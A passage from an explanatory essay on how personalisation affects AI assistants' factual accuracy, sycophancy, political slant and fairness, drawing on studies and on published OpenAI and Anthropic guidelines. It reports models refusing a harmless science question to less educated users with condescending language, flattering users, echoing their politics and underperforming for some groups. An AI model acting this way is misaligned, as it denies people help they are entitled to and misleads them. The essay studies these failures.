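The two kinds of personalisation also had different effects. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the memory chatbot, although they didn't report more intimate conversations than the other groups. People in the control and memory groups ended the study less comfortable asking other humans for advice, but people in the survey group did not. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it is less likely to replace a friend.

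None of the reported outcomes shows whether the advice improved anyone's relationships. The topics were also assigned, and five days is short compared with the months people spend using an assistant.

### Whether AI judges can assess personalisation

Studies with hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge which response is better personalised. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared such judges with people. The researchers took facts about 47 real chatbot users from the users' past conversations, had five models write a generic and a personalised response to new prompts, and asked three people and the same five models which response they preferred.

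The human raters found 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. All five AI judges scored the personalised responses higher than the people did. The best judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (about 0.37), but the human raters' scores correlated even less with one another (about 0.33 on average), so part of the mismatch reflects disagreement among people. That disagreement doesn't explain why all the AI judges erred in the same direction. The raters were also judging on behalf of someone else, and the actual user might have disagreed with all of them.

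Some judges seemed to reward responses just for mentioning the user. Several of the open models gave higher scores to responses with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", though such phrases made almost no difference to the human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these responses down more than people did. Among the five models, those that wrote such phrases most often also rewarded them most.

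The models also selected too many facts as relevant. People judged that about 20% of the facts about a user should affect the response to a given prompt, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Before training on the human judgements, one small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After training, its reasoning was that a basic definition should stay the same. The share of its selected facts that people also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

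*APM* (2026) shows that responses can get higher personalisation scores from an AI judge without using any information about the user. When the researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no such information, one judge's personalisation score rose by 369%. Giving the judge a user profile to compare with the response reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

AI judges can also miss responses that should have used a fact and didn't. *PersEvalBench* (2026) included 36 such responses in a set of 100 scenarios that people also judged. The two human raters each caught 34 of them, and the best AI judge with reported results caught 23. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a user with an allergy or an illness, because a response that ignores the fact may look good.

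By contrast, *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 90% of 419 comparisons. The raters, all computer science graduate students, compared responses from two small models before and after training. Those responses may have differed in general quality, which is easier to judge than whether a response suits one person.

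The simulated users in the study by Kirk and colleagues support the same explanation. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile and actual conversations, and ranked the four models. Its overall scores for the models matched the human ones almost perfectly. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% when the researchers predicted the favourite from the person's own ratings. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to decide which of two systems people prefer on average, but not which response to give a particular user.

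For individual training, the 67% win rate is better evidence than the 85% and 80% in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison with Poddar's method. The 67% came from the people whose tastes the system had learned, while the higher figures came from AI judges.

### When users like a worse answer

Even a perfect record of what users like may be the wrong target. Arena records what people thought of a response when they read it, and nobody checks whether the code still worked a week later or the advice turned out well. For example, a cook who votes for a confident "Yes, it's edible!" votes before anyone has eaten the food.

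The study by Fradkin and colleagues seems to confirm this worry. When the router used the user's tastes, it chose models that scored lower on an index of knowledge, reasoning and programming benchmarks. These models averaged 63, compared with 68 for those it chose without the user's tastes and 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers can reply that accuracy was still what users valued most. The benchmark scores also don't show that the chosen responses were less accurate. The index tests things like competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, while Arena users ask for many kinds of help, including help with writing. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy grades, so a model with a lower benchmark score often gives the more accurate response to a given prompt.

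But valuing accuracy most is compatible with trading it away. Most of its value lay in avoiding very bad answers. A typical user would pick a perfect response over one graded 7, a grade that allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, only 57% of the time. Making a response longer by one standard deviation gave it a 60% chance of winning. On the study's scale, dropping from 10 to 7 costs 0.29 and the extra length adds 0.39, so the longer response with the error beats the shorter perfect one:

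1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.39 − 0.29)) ≈ 52%

The model also estimates that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. The data fit about equally well if 10% of users slightly prefer less accurate answers, and some of the 16% may only seem indifferent because the AI judge misgraded the responses. A router using this estimate would still choose a false answer with a nicer table over a true one for such a user. Few people would ask for this, and some of these users probably voted as they did because they couldn't tell which answer was true.

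Training on preferences can change the responses themselves in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues found that their two trained models wrote longer responses, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend, all of which were associated with higher ratings. The trained models also gave more specific answers, and specificity predicted high ratings more strongly than flattery or friendliness did. So people's ratings contain useful information about quality, but people also give high ratings to things that may harm them.

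A system could let tastes decide only among responses that are accurate enough. If the user's confidence target is 90%, the router first discards every response with less than a 90% chance of being right, then picks the one the user would like best. The cook could still get tables and emoji, but with a target of 99.9%, the router would discard the answer "edible" however it was formatted. In the Arena formula, by contrast, enough length and formatting can make up for almost any error.

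## How tailoring distorts facts

Discarding inaccurate responses works only if the system's estimate of accuracy doesn't depend on who is asking. This is hard to guarantee because the model receives facts about the user in the same text as the query. As a result, information that should affect only an answer's form or advice can also change its factual claims.

Some facts about a user are evidence about the question. If the cook lives where death caps are unusually common, the mushroom is more likely to be poisonous, and the assistant should lower its estimate of 95%. The cook's politics, education and hopes for dinner have no such bearing. Let P(c | e) be the probability of a claim c given the evidence e. If u is a fact about the user that has no bearing on c, then

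P(c | e, u) = P(c | e)

An assistant that changes its estimate because of u is distorting the facts.

### How to measure the distortion

A tester can look for this by asking one factual question under two different profiles. A single answer under each is not enough, because a model may give two different answers to the same query by chance. The tester has to repeat the question under each profile and calculate

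effect of the profile = average gap between answers under different profiles − average gap between answers under the same profile

Suppose an assistant, over many repeats, calls the mushroom edible 80% of the time under one profile and 60% under another. Two answers from different profiles disagree 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). But two answers from the same profile disagree 40% of the time on average, so changing the profile adds only 4 percentage points.

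For yes-or-no questions, this added disagreement is always the square of the difference between the two rates. Here, "edible" is 20 points more common under one profile than under the other, so the added disagreement is only 0.2², or 0.04. Because a large shift can produce such a small figure, the tester should report the shift's direction and size as well as the added disagreement.

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) uses an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then checks that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which wouldn't show that the answers are the same, because a small study can miss a real effect.

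Xia rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, such as neutral, anxious or less educated, without changing the medical facts. The models diagnosed each version three times. When the style stayed the same, the overlap in wording between two answers averaged 0.640, where 1 means exactly the same words. When the style changed from neutral to anxious, the overlap fell by 0.016 (95% confidence interval: 0.005 to 0.027). The fall is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it is well within the limit of 0.05 Xia had set.

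The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a count of shared words could miss an important change, such as an added or removed "not". It can also suggest a loss that didn't happen. When Xia checked whether the answers repeated key terms from each case, the change of style seemed to lose 6.85 percentage points of the facts, but the models had often used the patient's own words for a symptom instead of the medical term on the checklist. Testers therefore have to compare what the answers mean, and for a factual question the simplest way is to check whether each answer is right.

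### When a profile causes a factual error

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model answers correctly from the query alone but incorrectly when it also has information about the user. They suspected that such errors are most likely when a question resembles something the user has discussed before. For example, if a user often chats about one film director, a model might give that director's birthplace when asked for another director's.

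Their benchmark, PFQABench, is built around such cases. For each of 500 users with long conversation histories, the researchers found a factual question that was close in topic to the history but couldn't be answered from it. They added one personal question per user that a model could answer only from the history. They used half of the 1,000 questions for training and half for testing.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four ways of supplying the history, such as a summary or a selection of relevant conversations. Across these combinations, the models answered only 9% to 40% of the factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell further when the models received more of the history.

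These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the prompts told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, neither of which contained the answers. A model that followed this instruction literally would have failed every factual question. An assistant free to ignore irrelevant memories would probably do better.

The proposed correction, FPPS, changes the model's internal numbers while it writes. (The researchers call this steering, but it doesn't involve adding instructions to the prompt.) A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. FPPS works in three steps:

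1. It finds the layer where the history most changes how likely the model is to produce the correct answer.
2. A probe at that layer estimates the probability, p̂, that the history is interfering with a factual answer instead of helping with a personal one.
3. Depending on p̂, FPPS reduces or increases the influence of the history.

The last step has three versions. Let h be the numbers at the chosen layer, and v the part of them that comes from adding the history. The hard version replaces h with h − v whenever p̂ reaches a threshold, and otherwise does nothing. The soft version always makes a graded change:

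new h = h + γ(p̂ − 0.5)s

Here s is the difference between the model's typical numbers for factual answers and for personal ones, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the change. The change pushes the model towards a factual answer when p̂ is above 0.5 and towards using the history when p̂ is below 0.5. The mixed version uses the hard rule above the threshold and the soft rule below it.

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a summary of each user's history, the results were:

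| Correction | Personal questions right | Factual questions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% | 34.6% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% | 60.8% |

The hard version removes the history's influence without teaching the model anything, so the model must already have been able to answer most of the factual questions. It answered fewer personal questions correctly than the mixed version did, partly because its lower threshold here (0.25 instead of 0.5) made it remove the history more often.

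The probe may have learned to recognise the kind of question instead of the harm done by the history, because the personal questions came from one collection and the factual ones from two others. Many real queries are both personal and factual. For example, a parent who asks how much of a medicine is safe for their daughter needs the assistant to remember her weight and get the facts about the drug right. FPPS also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so only someone who runs the model can apply it.

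Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on people who learn from a personalised assistant. Small models played students and larger ones played teachers, on questions that the students couldn't answer alone. Students whose teachers used a history were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with ordinary teachers, and the mixed correction recovered 7.0%. But the researchers told ordinary teachers to give detailed, step-by-step explanations and personalised teachers to give concise answers. The students with personalised teachers may have learned less because they received shorter explanations.

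### Agreeing with users and echoing their politics

A profile can also cause errors that flatter the user. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, or echoing their views, at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied whether sycophancy increases as a model receives more information about a user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday queries, averaging about 90 each.

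The researchers then gave five models either these conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice about ten everyday conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that the poster had. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

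| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The rule for facts like a date of birth also applies to judgements about whether someone behaved badly in these conflicts, because the students' conversations contained no evidence about the conflicts. The researchers had rewritten the stories so that any of the students could plausibly have told them.

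Much of the full conversations' effect on sycophancy may have been unrelated to the user. When Jain and colleagues supplied unrelated, artificial conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

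The researchers gave the models an instruction to personalise the response along with each memory profile, so the profiles' much larger effect may be due to the instruction as much as to the facts. Companies build and use memory in their own ways, so we can't tell from these figures how often their products flatter users. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a model can have a profile without becoming more sycophantic.

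Models echoed a user's politics, by contrast, more closely when they could infer them accurately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible US government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how well each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher where a model could describe their politics very accurately than where it had inferred nothing.

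Unrelated text could make a model more agreeable, but a model echoed a student's politics only if the conversations revealed them. A model can choose a policy the student likes without saying anything false. But a student who always reads about such policies may think the alternatives are fewer or weaker than they are.

### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of political slant in people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times in the user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news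 and voting advice.

The participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without information about which answers had used memory.

Using the same subtraction as in the paired test, the researchers found that the gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers with the same setting. This shows that memory changed the slant. It doesn't show that memory made the answers less balanced, although the researchers describe the result as more partisan slant.

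With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations (about 0.08 points) towards the user's own party. The effect is small, and the figures may change because the analysis is preliminary.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

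An average this small could come from small shifts in most answers or large shifts in a few. If one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's party and the rest stayed the same, the average shift would also be about 0.08. At least one answer did move that much. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on got an answer that recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

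Moving towards a user's party can also make an answer more balanced. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked ChatGPT for voting advice, the answer favoured the Democratic side without memory (−1.5) and neither side with it (0). A good test therefore compares each answer with the evidence as well as with the other answers.

The test could also have missed some personalisation. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may receive the user's name and approximate location, and either might influence both sets of answers.

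### Worse answers for some users

A profile can also make an answer less accurate without moving it towards anything the user believes. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before multiple-choice questions and changed the person's education, English and country. In one experiment on 1,000 science questions, Claude Opus and GPT-4 scored as follows:

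| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% |

GPT-4's scores barely changed here, but with another set of biographies they fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users. Claude's scores fell most for less educated Iranian users. Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one case, it refused a question about when ovulation occurs because the subject was unrelated to the user's interests, which included fishing and folk music.

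Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be part of the cause, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies may have exaggerated the effect, because some were close to caricature. Some of Claude's answers imitated the user's broken English, so some of the errors may have come from the model treating the biography as a character to play rather than a description of the user.

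These models are more than two years old, and the best current ones did much better in Xia's experiment. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's diagnoses were right 97.9% to 99.1% of the time across the six writing styles, Claude Fable 5.2's 97.5% to 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 96.7% to 97.8%. The results in English were just as stable. For two other models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4-Max, some confidence intervals went slightly beyond the 3-point limit Xia set for accuracy, so a small effect remains possible.

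This is good evidence that a patient's writing style alone no longer causes large errors in these models. But it doesn't exactly repeat the earlier test, because Xia changed how patients wrote without stating their education or nationality. The patients also had common conditions that the best models almost always diagnosed correctly, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Every version also contained the same complete set of medical facts, whereas a real patient might leave some out. Xia reports that Omar and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that a patient's style did change the advice in conversations. Xia attributes this to the way style can affect which question the system asks next, and so which facts it receives.

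Less fluent users still get worse help with writing, at least from open models. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 models on 5,000 of the translations. They scored several aspects of the English, such as vocabulary and organisation, from 1 to 4. Each one-point rise in one of these scores raised the response's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so going from the bottom of one scale to the top would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

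The models didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses, but they did reproduce weak organisation and limited vocabulary. That defeats the purpose for someone who wants help with an email because their English is limited. Some of the loss in quality may be unavoidable because the translated requests didn't fully preserve the original meaning. People who checked a sample scored them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

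Stating any identity can make an answer longer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 medical questions, either with no introduction or with a line presenting the user as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. The answers averaged 188 words with no introduction, 259 for the patient, and 268 each for the physician and the researcher. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, they estimated that stating an identity lengthened answers by about 45%, with no significant difference between patients and physicians.

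This is a change in form, and the researchers didn't measure whether the longer answers were better. But it doesn't look like good tailoring, since a physician and a patient rarely need the same amount of explanation. It also complicates the paired test, because comparing a physician with an anonymous user would suggest that expertise makes answers longer, when the cause is that the user has stated an identity. It is fairer to compare two users who have both stated identities.

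### When a difference is justified

The paired test can detect a difference, but someone still has to decide whether it is justified. One way is to put the two answers side by side and ask whether both can be true, and whether the fact about the user gives a good reason for the difference:

| Difference | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only a pregnant user gets a warning about alcohol | Yes | The warning is true whoever reads it, but only this user needs it |
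| A child's dose is smaller than an adult's | Yes | The doses are for different bodies, and both are right |
| An expert gets the Latin name and a beginner the common one | Yes | Both names refer to the same species |
| A richer user reads that there are direct flights and a poorer one that there are none | No | The timetable doesn't depend on income |
| A less educated user gets a refusal to a harmless science question | No | The user has as much use for the answer as anyone |
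| Two users describe the same quarrel, and only one learns that they were in the wrong | No | The profiles contain no evidence about the quarrel |

The safety warnings in the study by Sadi and colleagues are harder to classify. On another 50 questions, the models included a warning for 99.2% of patients, 94.4% of physicians, 90.8% of anonymous users and 89.6% of researchers. According to the patient's line, they had just been prescribed a medicine. That is a good reason for extra caution on questions about drugs, but not on the questions about ladders or kitchen fires that were also included.

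Emphasis is harder still, because two answers can contain only true sentences and leave opposite impressions. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both ask how tariffs have affected the country, and one answer focuses on prices while the other focuses on factory jobs. The rule for omissions in short answers applies here too. If either user would change their mind about what the tariffs did after reading the other's answer, their own answer left out something important. If one of them instead ran a factory and asked what the tariffs meant for the business, the answer should concentrate on the business.

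A system could also pass every test for unwanted differences by ignoring the user. It would tell the Democrat and the Republican the same thing about tariffs, but it would also fail to warn the pregnant user. Testers therefore need some pairs of profiles that should get the same answer and others that should get different answers. They should mark the system down for a missing warning as well as for a changed fact.

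## Keeping tailored answers honest

To keep an assistant from bending facts to suit its users, a developer has to decide which parts of an answer a user's circumstances may change. The mushroom example suggests this division:

| Part of the answer | May it vary with the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order, length and vocabulary | Yes | The parent reads the poison centre's number first, and the student reads the Latin name |
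| Time spent | Yes | The quiz player gets an answer in ten seconds and the student in ten minutes |
| Threshold for answering | Yes | The player's target is 50% and the cook's is over 99.9% |
| Recommended action | Yes | The player should say "edible" and the cook should throw the mushroom away |
| Probability of a fact | No | The mushroom is 95% likely to be edible, whoever asks |
| Standing of the evidence | No | A photograph can't rule out a death cap, even for a cook who hopes it can |
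| Warnings that bear on this user's safety | No | The cook reads about death caps even after asking for short answers |

The last row means that the AI system keeps every warning a user needs, even if that user prefers short or cheerful answers. Different users may still get different warnings, because their needs differ.

Some permitted differences can look like changes of fact. If the assistant tells the player "edible" and the cook "I don't know", the cook could fairly complain that it did know something. When the assistant abstains, it should therefore say how far the evidence falls short, as in "It's probably edible, but I'm not sure enough for you to eat it."

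Fitting an answer to the user's available time is harder, because a system that has worked for ten seconds has less to go on than one that has worked for ten minutes. It might honestly give a 70% chance that something is edible at first and 95% later. If the quick estimate is well calibrated, it equals the average of the estimates that a longer look would produce. Suppose a longer look always ends at either 95% or 20%. To average 70%, two thirds of the longer looks must end at 95% and one third at 20%. So one in three users who get the quick verdict "edible" would see it reversed if they waited. The assistant may give the quick estimate, but it has to say that it is quick.

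### When two users compare answers

A simple test covers most of the table. If two users see each other's answers and learn each other's circumstances, they should find no contradiction, and each should still accept their own answer. The two colleagues who asked ChatGPT about longer reasoning ran this test by accident, and ChatGPT's answers failed it.

The circumstances matter as much as the answers. Once the player learns that the other person was cooking dinner, both can see that "edible" and "don't eat it" rest on the same 95% and don't conflict. If the assistant had told the cook that the mushroom was poisonous, to make sure nobody ate it, the cook would have been just as safe, but the two could have discovered the lie by comparing answers.

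Contested political questions are harder. Suppose two residents of a city about to vote on rent control ask an assistant whether the policy worked in San Francisco. One has told it that they campaign for tenants, and the other that they distrust regulation. Diamond, McQuade and Qian studied San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019). The extension made tenants 20% less likely to move, which protected many from being forced out of the city. But the affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%, which probably raised other people's rents in the long run.

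An assistant could give the campaigner only the first finding and the sceptic only the second. If they swapped answers, they would find no false sentences and no contradictions. But one would have concluded that rent control worked and the other that it failed, and both would reconsider after reading the missing half. The test therefore has to compare the conclusions people draw as well as the sentences they read.

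Both residents should get both findings. They may still disagree, because the evidence doesn't settle how to weigh the security of today's tenants against the rents of future ones, and the assistant can say so. Many people read only the beginning of an answer, so party loyalty is a poor reason to order the findings differently for each resident.

If each resident asked for a campaign speech, one-sided answers would be acceptable, because the residents would know they had asked for one side and would say so when they compared speeches. The speeches still couldn't contain false figures.

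Passing the test doesn't make an answer true, because an assistant can make the same mistake with everyone. Comparing answers two at a time can also miss a conflict. Suppose the assistant tells one person that at least one of two mushrooms is safe, another that the first mushroom isn't, and a third that the second mushroom isn't. The three statements can't all be true, even though any two of them can.

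Developers can avoid this problem by having the system settle the facts once and then write each user's answer from that account. In the first step, the system would see personal facts that bear on the question, such as a child's weight when a parent asks about a dose, but not the parent's politics. Like the FPPS correction, this depends on the system recognising which facts are relevant. It also takes longer, so it suits the cook's question better than the parent's.

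### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

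The rules most relevant to tailoring are in a new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the principle that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model has to weigh the benefit of using a remembered fact against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

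When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. In another, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues.

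According to KIberblick, OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This applies the two-user test to one person, comparing the answers they would get with and without personalisation. If users ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and correctly.

That last duty may be hard to meet. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT often gave users wrong information about whether it had their name, so its explanations of why it wrote something may be no more reliable. The duty also helps only users who ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, takes the new guidance to mean that the model should work context in silently or naturally where it can. That makes answers smoother, but users who don't notice that an answer was tailored will have no reason to ask about it.

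Mowshowitz mainly criticises the Spec's new examples. Many have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. The pregnancy example seems open to this objection, because hardly anyone would think an assistant should announce a pregnancy to a user's colleagues.

A user who mentioned an eating disorder a year ago might now ask for a diet plan for a marathon. Taking the disorder into account could prevent serious harm. But mentioning it could hurt someone who has recovered, and if the assistant adjusts the plan without mentioning it, the user can't see why. The assistant could ask whether the user has any past or present health conditions that the plan should allow for. This lets the user raise the subject, though someone who is ill may choose not to.

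*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI revises these rules often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

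Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (January 2026) argue that rigid rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, but accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. An outsider who finds that two users got different answers to the same question may therefore struggle to tell whether Anthropic intended the difference.

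Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider both a user's immediate desires and the final goals behind a request. Claude should read the request neither too literally nor too liberally. A person who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while one who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them.

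The constitution's honesty standard rules out white lies and false impressions that Claude creates on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude would break this rule if it gave the tenants' campaigner only half of the San Francisco findings to please them. But a model's training can also slant an answer this way without any intent to mislead, and the campaigner would be just as misinformed. The two-user test doesn't depend on intent, so it would detect the slant in either case.

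OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of the constitution. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Simon Willison quoted in May. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Such tests matter more to users than the wording of the rules.

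### Claims that an assistant can't check

Most of these rules assume that the assistant's information about the user is true. Usually the only source is what the user typed, and a false claim can do harm.

An assistant can start by asking what would happen if a user's claim about themselves were false. "I'm pregnant" makes an answer more cautious, so the assistant can accept it at once. If it is untrue, someone reads a warning they didn't need. "I'm a trained mushroom expert" could remove the warning about death caps, and if that is untrue, someone could die. The assistant can use Latin names for this user but should keep the warning, which a real expert can read in a few seconds.

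The quiz player's answer also depends on a claim. On the scale used for the cook and the player, "edible" is worth 0.90 to someone who is really playing a quiz and −49.05 to someone who is about to eat the mushroom. If a share h of the people who claim to be playing would in fact eat it, the average value of answering "edible" is

(1 − h) × 0.90 − h × 49.05

This is positive only while h is below about 1.8%, or one person in 55. The calculation gives a quiz point the same value as a good meal. Adding "for the quiz only, don't eat it" takes a second or two and makes the answer much safer for people whose claim is false.

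Claude's constitution recommends a similar exercise. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to harm others. Claude can fulfill other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers could do little damage.

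In its simplest form, the calculation is to help when

(1 − h) × benefit to an honest user > h × harm from a dishonest one

If one in a thousand senders would do harm, the assistant should help unless the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. Refusing because of one sender in a million makes sense only if the harm is about a million times the benefit.

A claim changes this calculation by changing h. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask about a dangerous drug intends harm. If 10% of the harmless askers say they are nurses and only 5% of the harmful ones do, then the risk among people who make the claim is about one in 2,000, half of what it was. But suppose word gets around that the claim unlocks the answer, and every harmful asker starts to make it. By Bayes' rule, the risk among self-described nurses rises to

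(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.01

That is one in a hundred, ten times the risk for askers in general. A claim that is easy to make is therefore weak evidence once people know what they gain by making it. A hospital's confirmation that everyone who uses its assistant is on staff is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake.

The facts stay the same whatever the assistant decides to tell each user. If it tells a nurse the maximum dose of a drug but declines to tell a stranger, the two answers don't contradict each other, provided that it tells the stranger it is declining. It would be lying if it told the stranger that no maximum dose exists or that it didn't know the dose.

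### Four safeguards for users

Even an assistant that follows all these rules will sometimes misjudge a user. Several safeguards give users a chance to notice:

| Safeguard | What the user learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the assumption made | Which fact the advice depends on | The assistant may not notice that it has assumed anything |
| Marking a quick answer as quick | How much checking lies behind it | A hurried user may skip the label |
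| Showing the stored profile and letting the user edit it | What the system has kept | It doesn't show what the model infers while writing |
| Offering an unpersonalised mode | What the answer is without the profile | It also removes facts that keep the user safe |

Stating the assumption takes the least effort, and the user sees it when it matters. A parent who read "This assumes that nobody has eaten any" would stop and write back. But an assistant can't state an assumption it hasn't noticed, and the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually missed the gap.

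In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. For a quick answer, a label such as "I've only checked this quickly, and a longer look could change it" might therefore work better than a small symbol, though nobody in the experiment was facing a deadline.

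People seem to like seeing their profile. Those who tried TalkTuner felt more in control, and its display of the chatbot's guesses helped them notice biased answers. But a feeling of control is poor evidence that a control works. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings, even if the settings did nothing useful. A company testing whether editing a profile helps should therefore check whether the answers change as they should, as well as ask whether users are happy.

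A profile page also helps only people who know about it, and most of the ChatGPT users in Wang and colleagues' study didn't. The assistant could link to the page whenever a stored fact has changed its advice.

An unpersonalised mode lets users run the two-user test on themselves. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) did something similar in *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, showing 40 Facebook users what the site's algorithm had left out of their feeds. More than half hadn't known there was an algorithm, and some were angry. Months later, the participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before but felt more in control of it.

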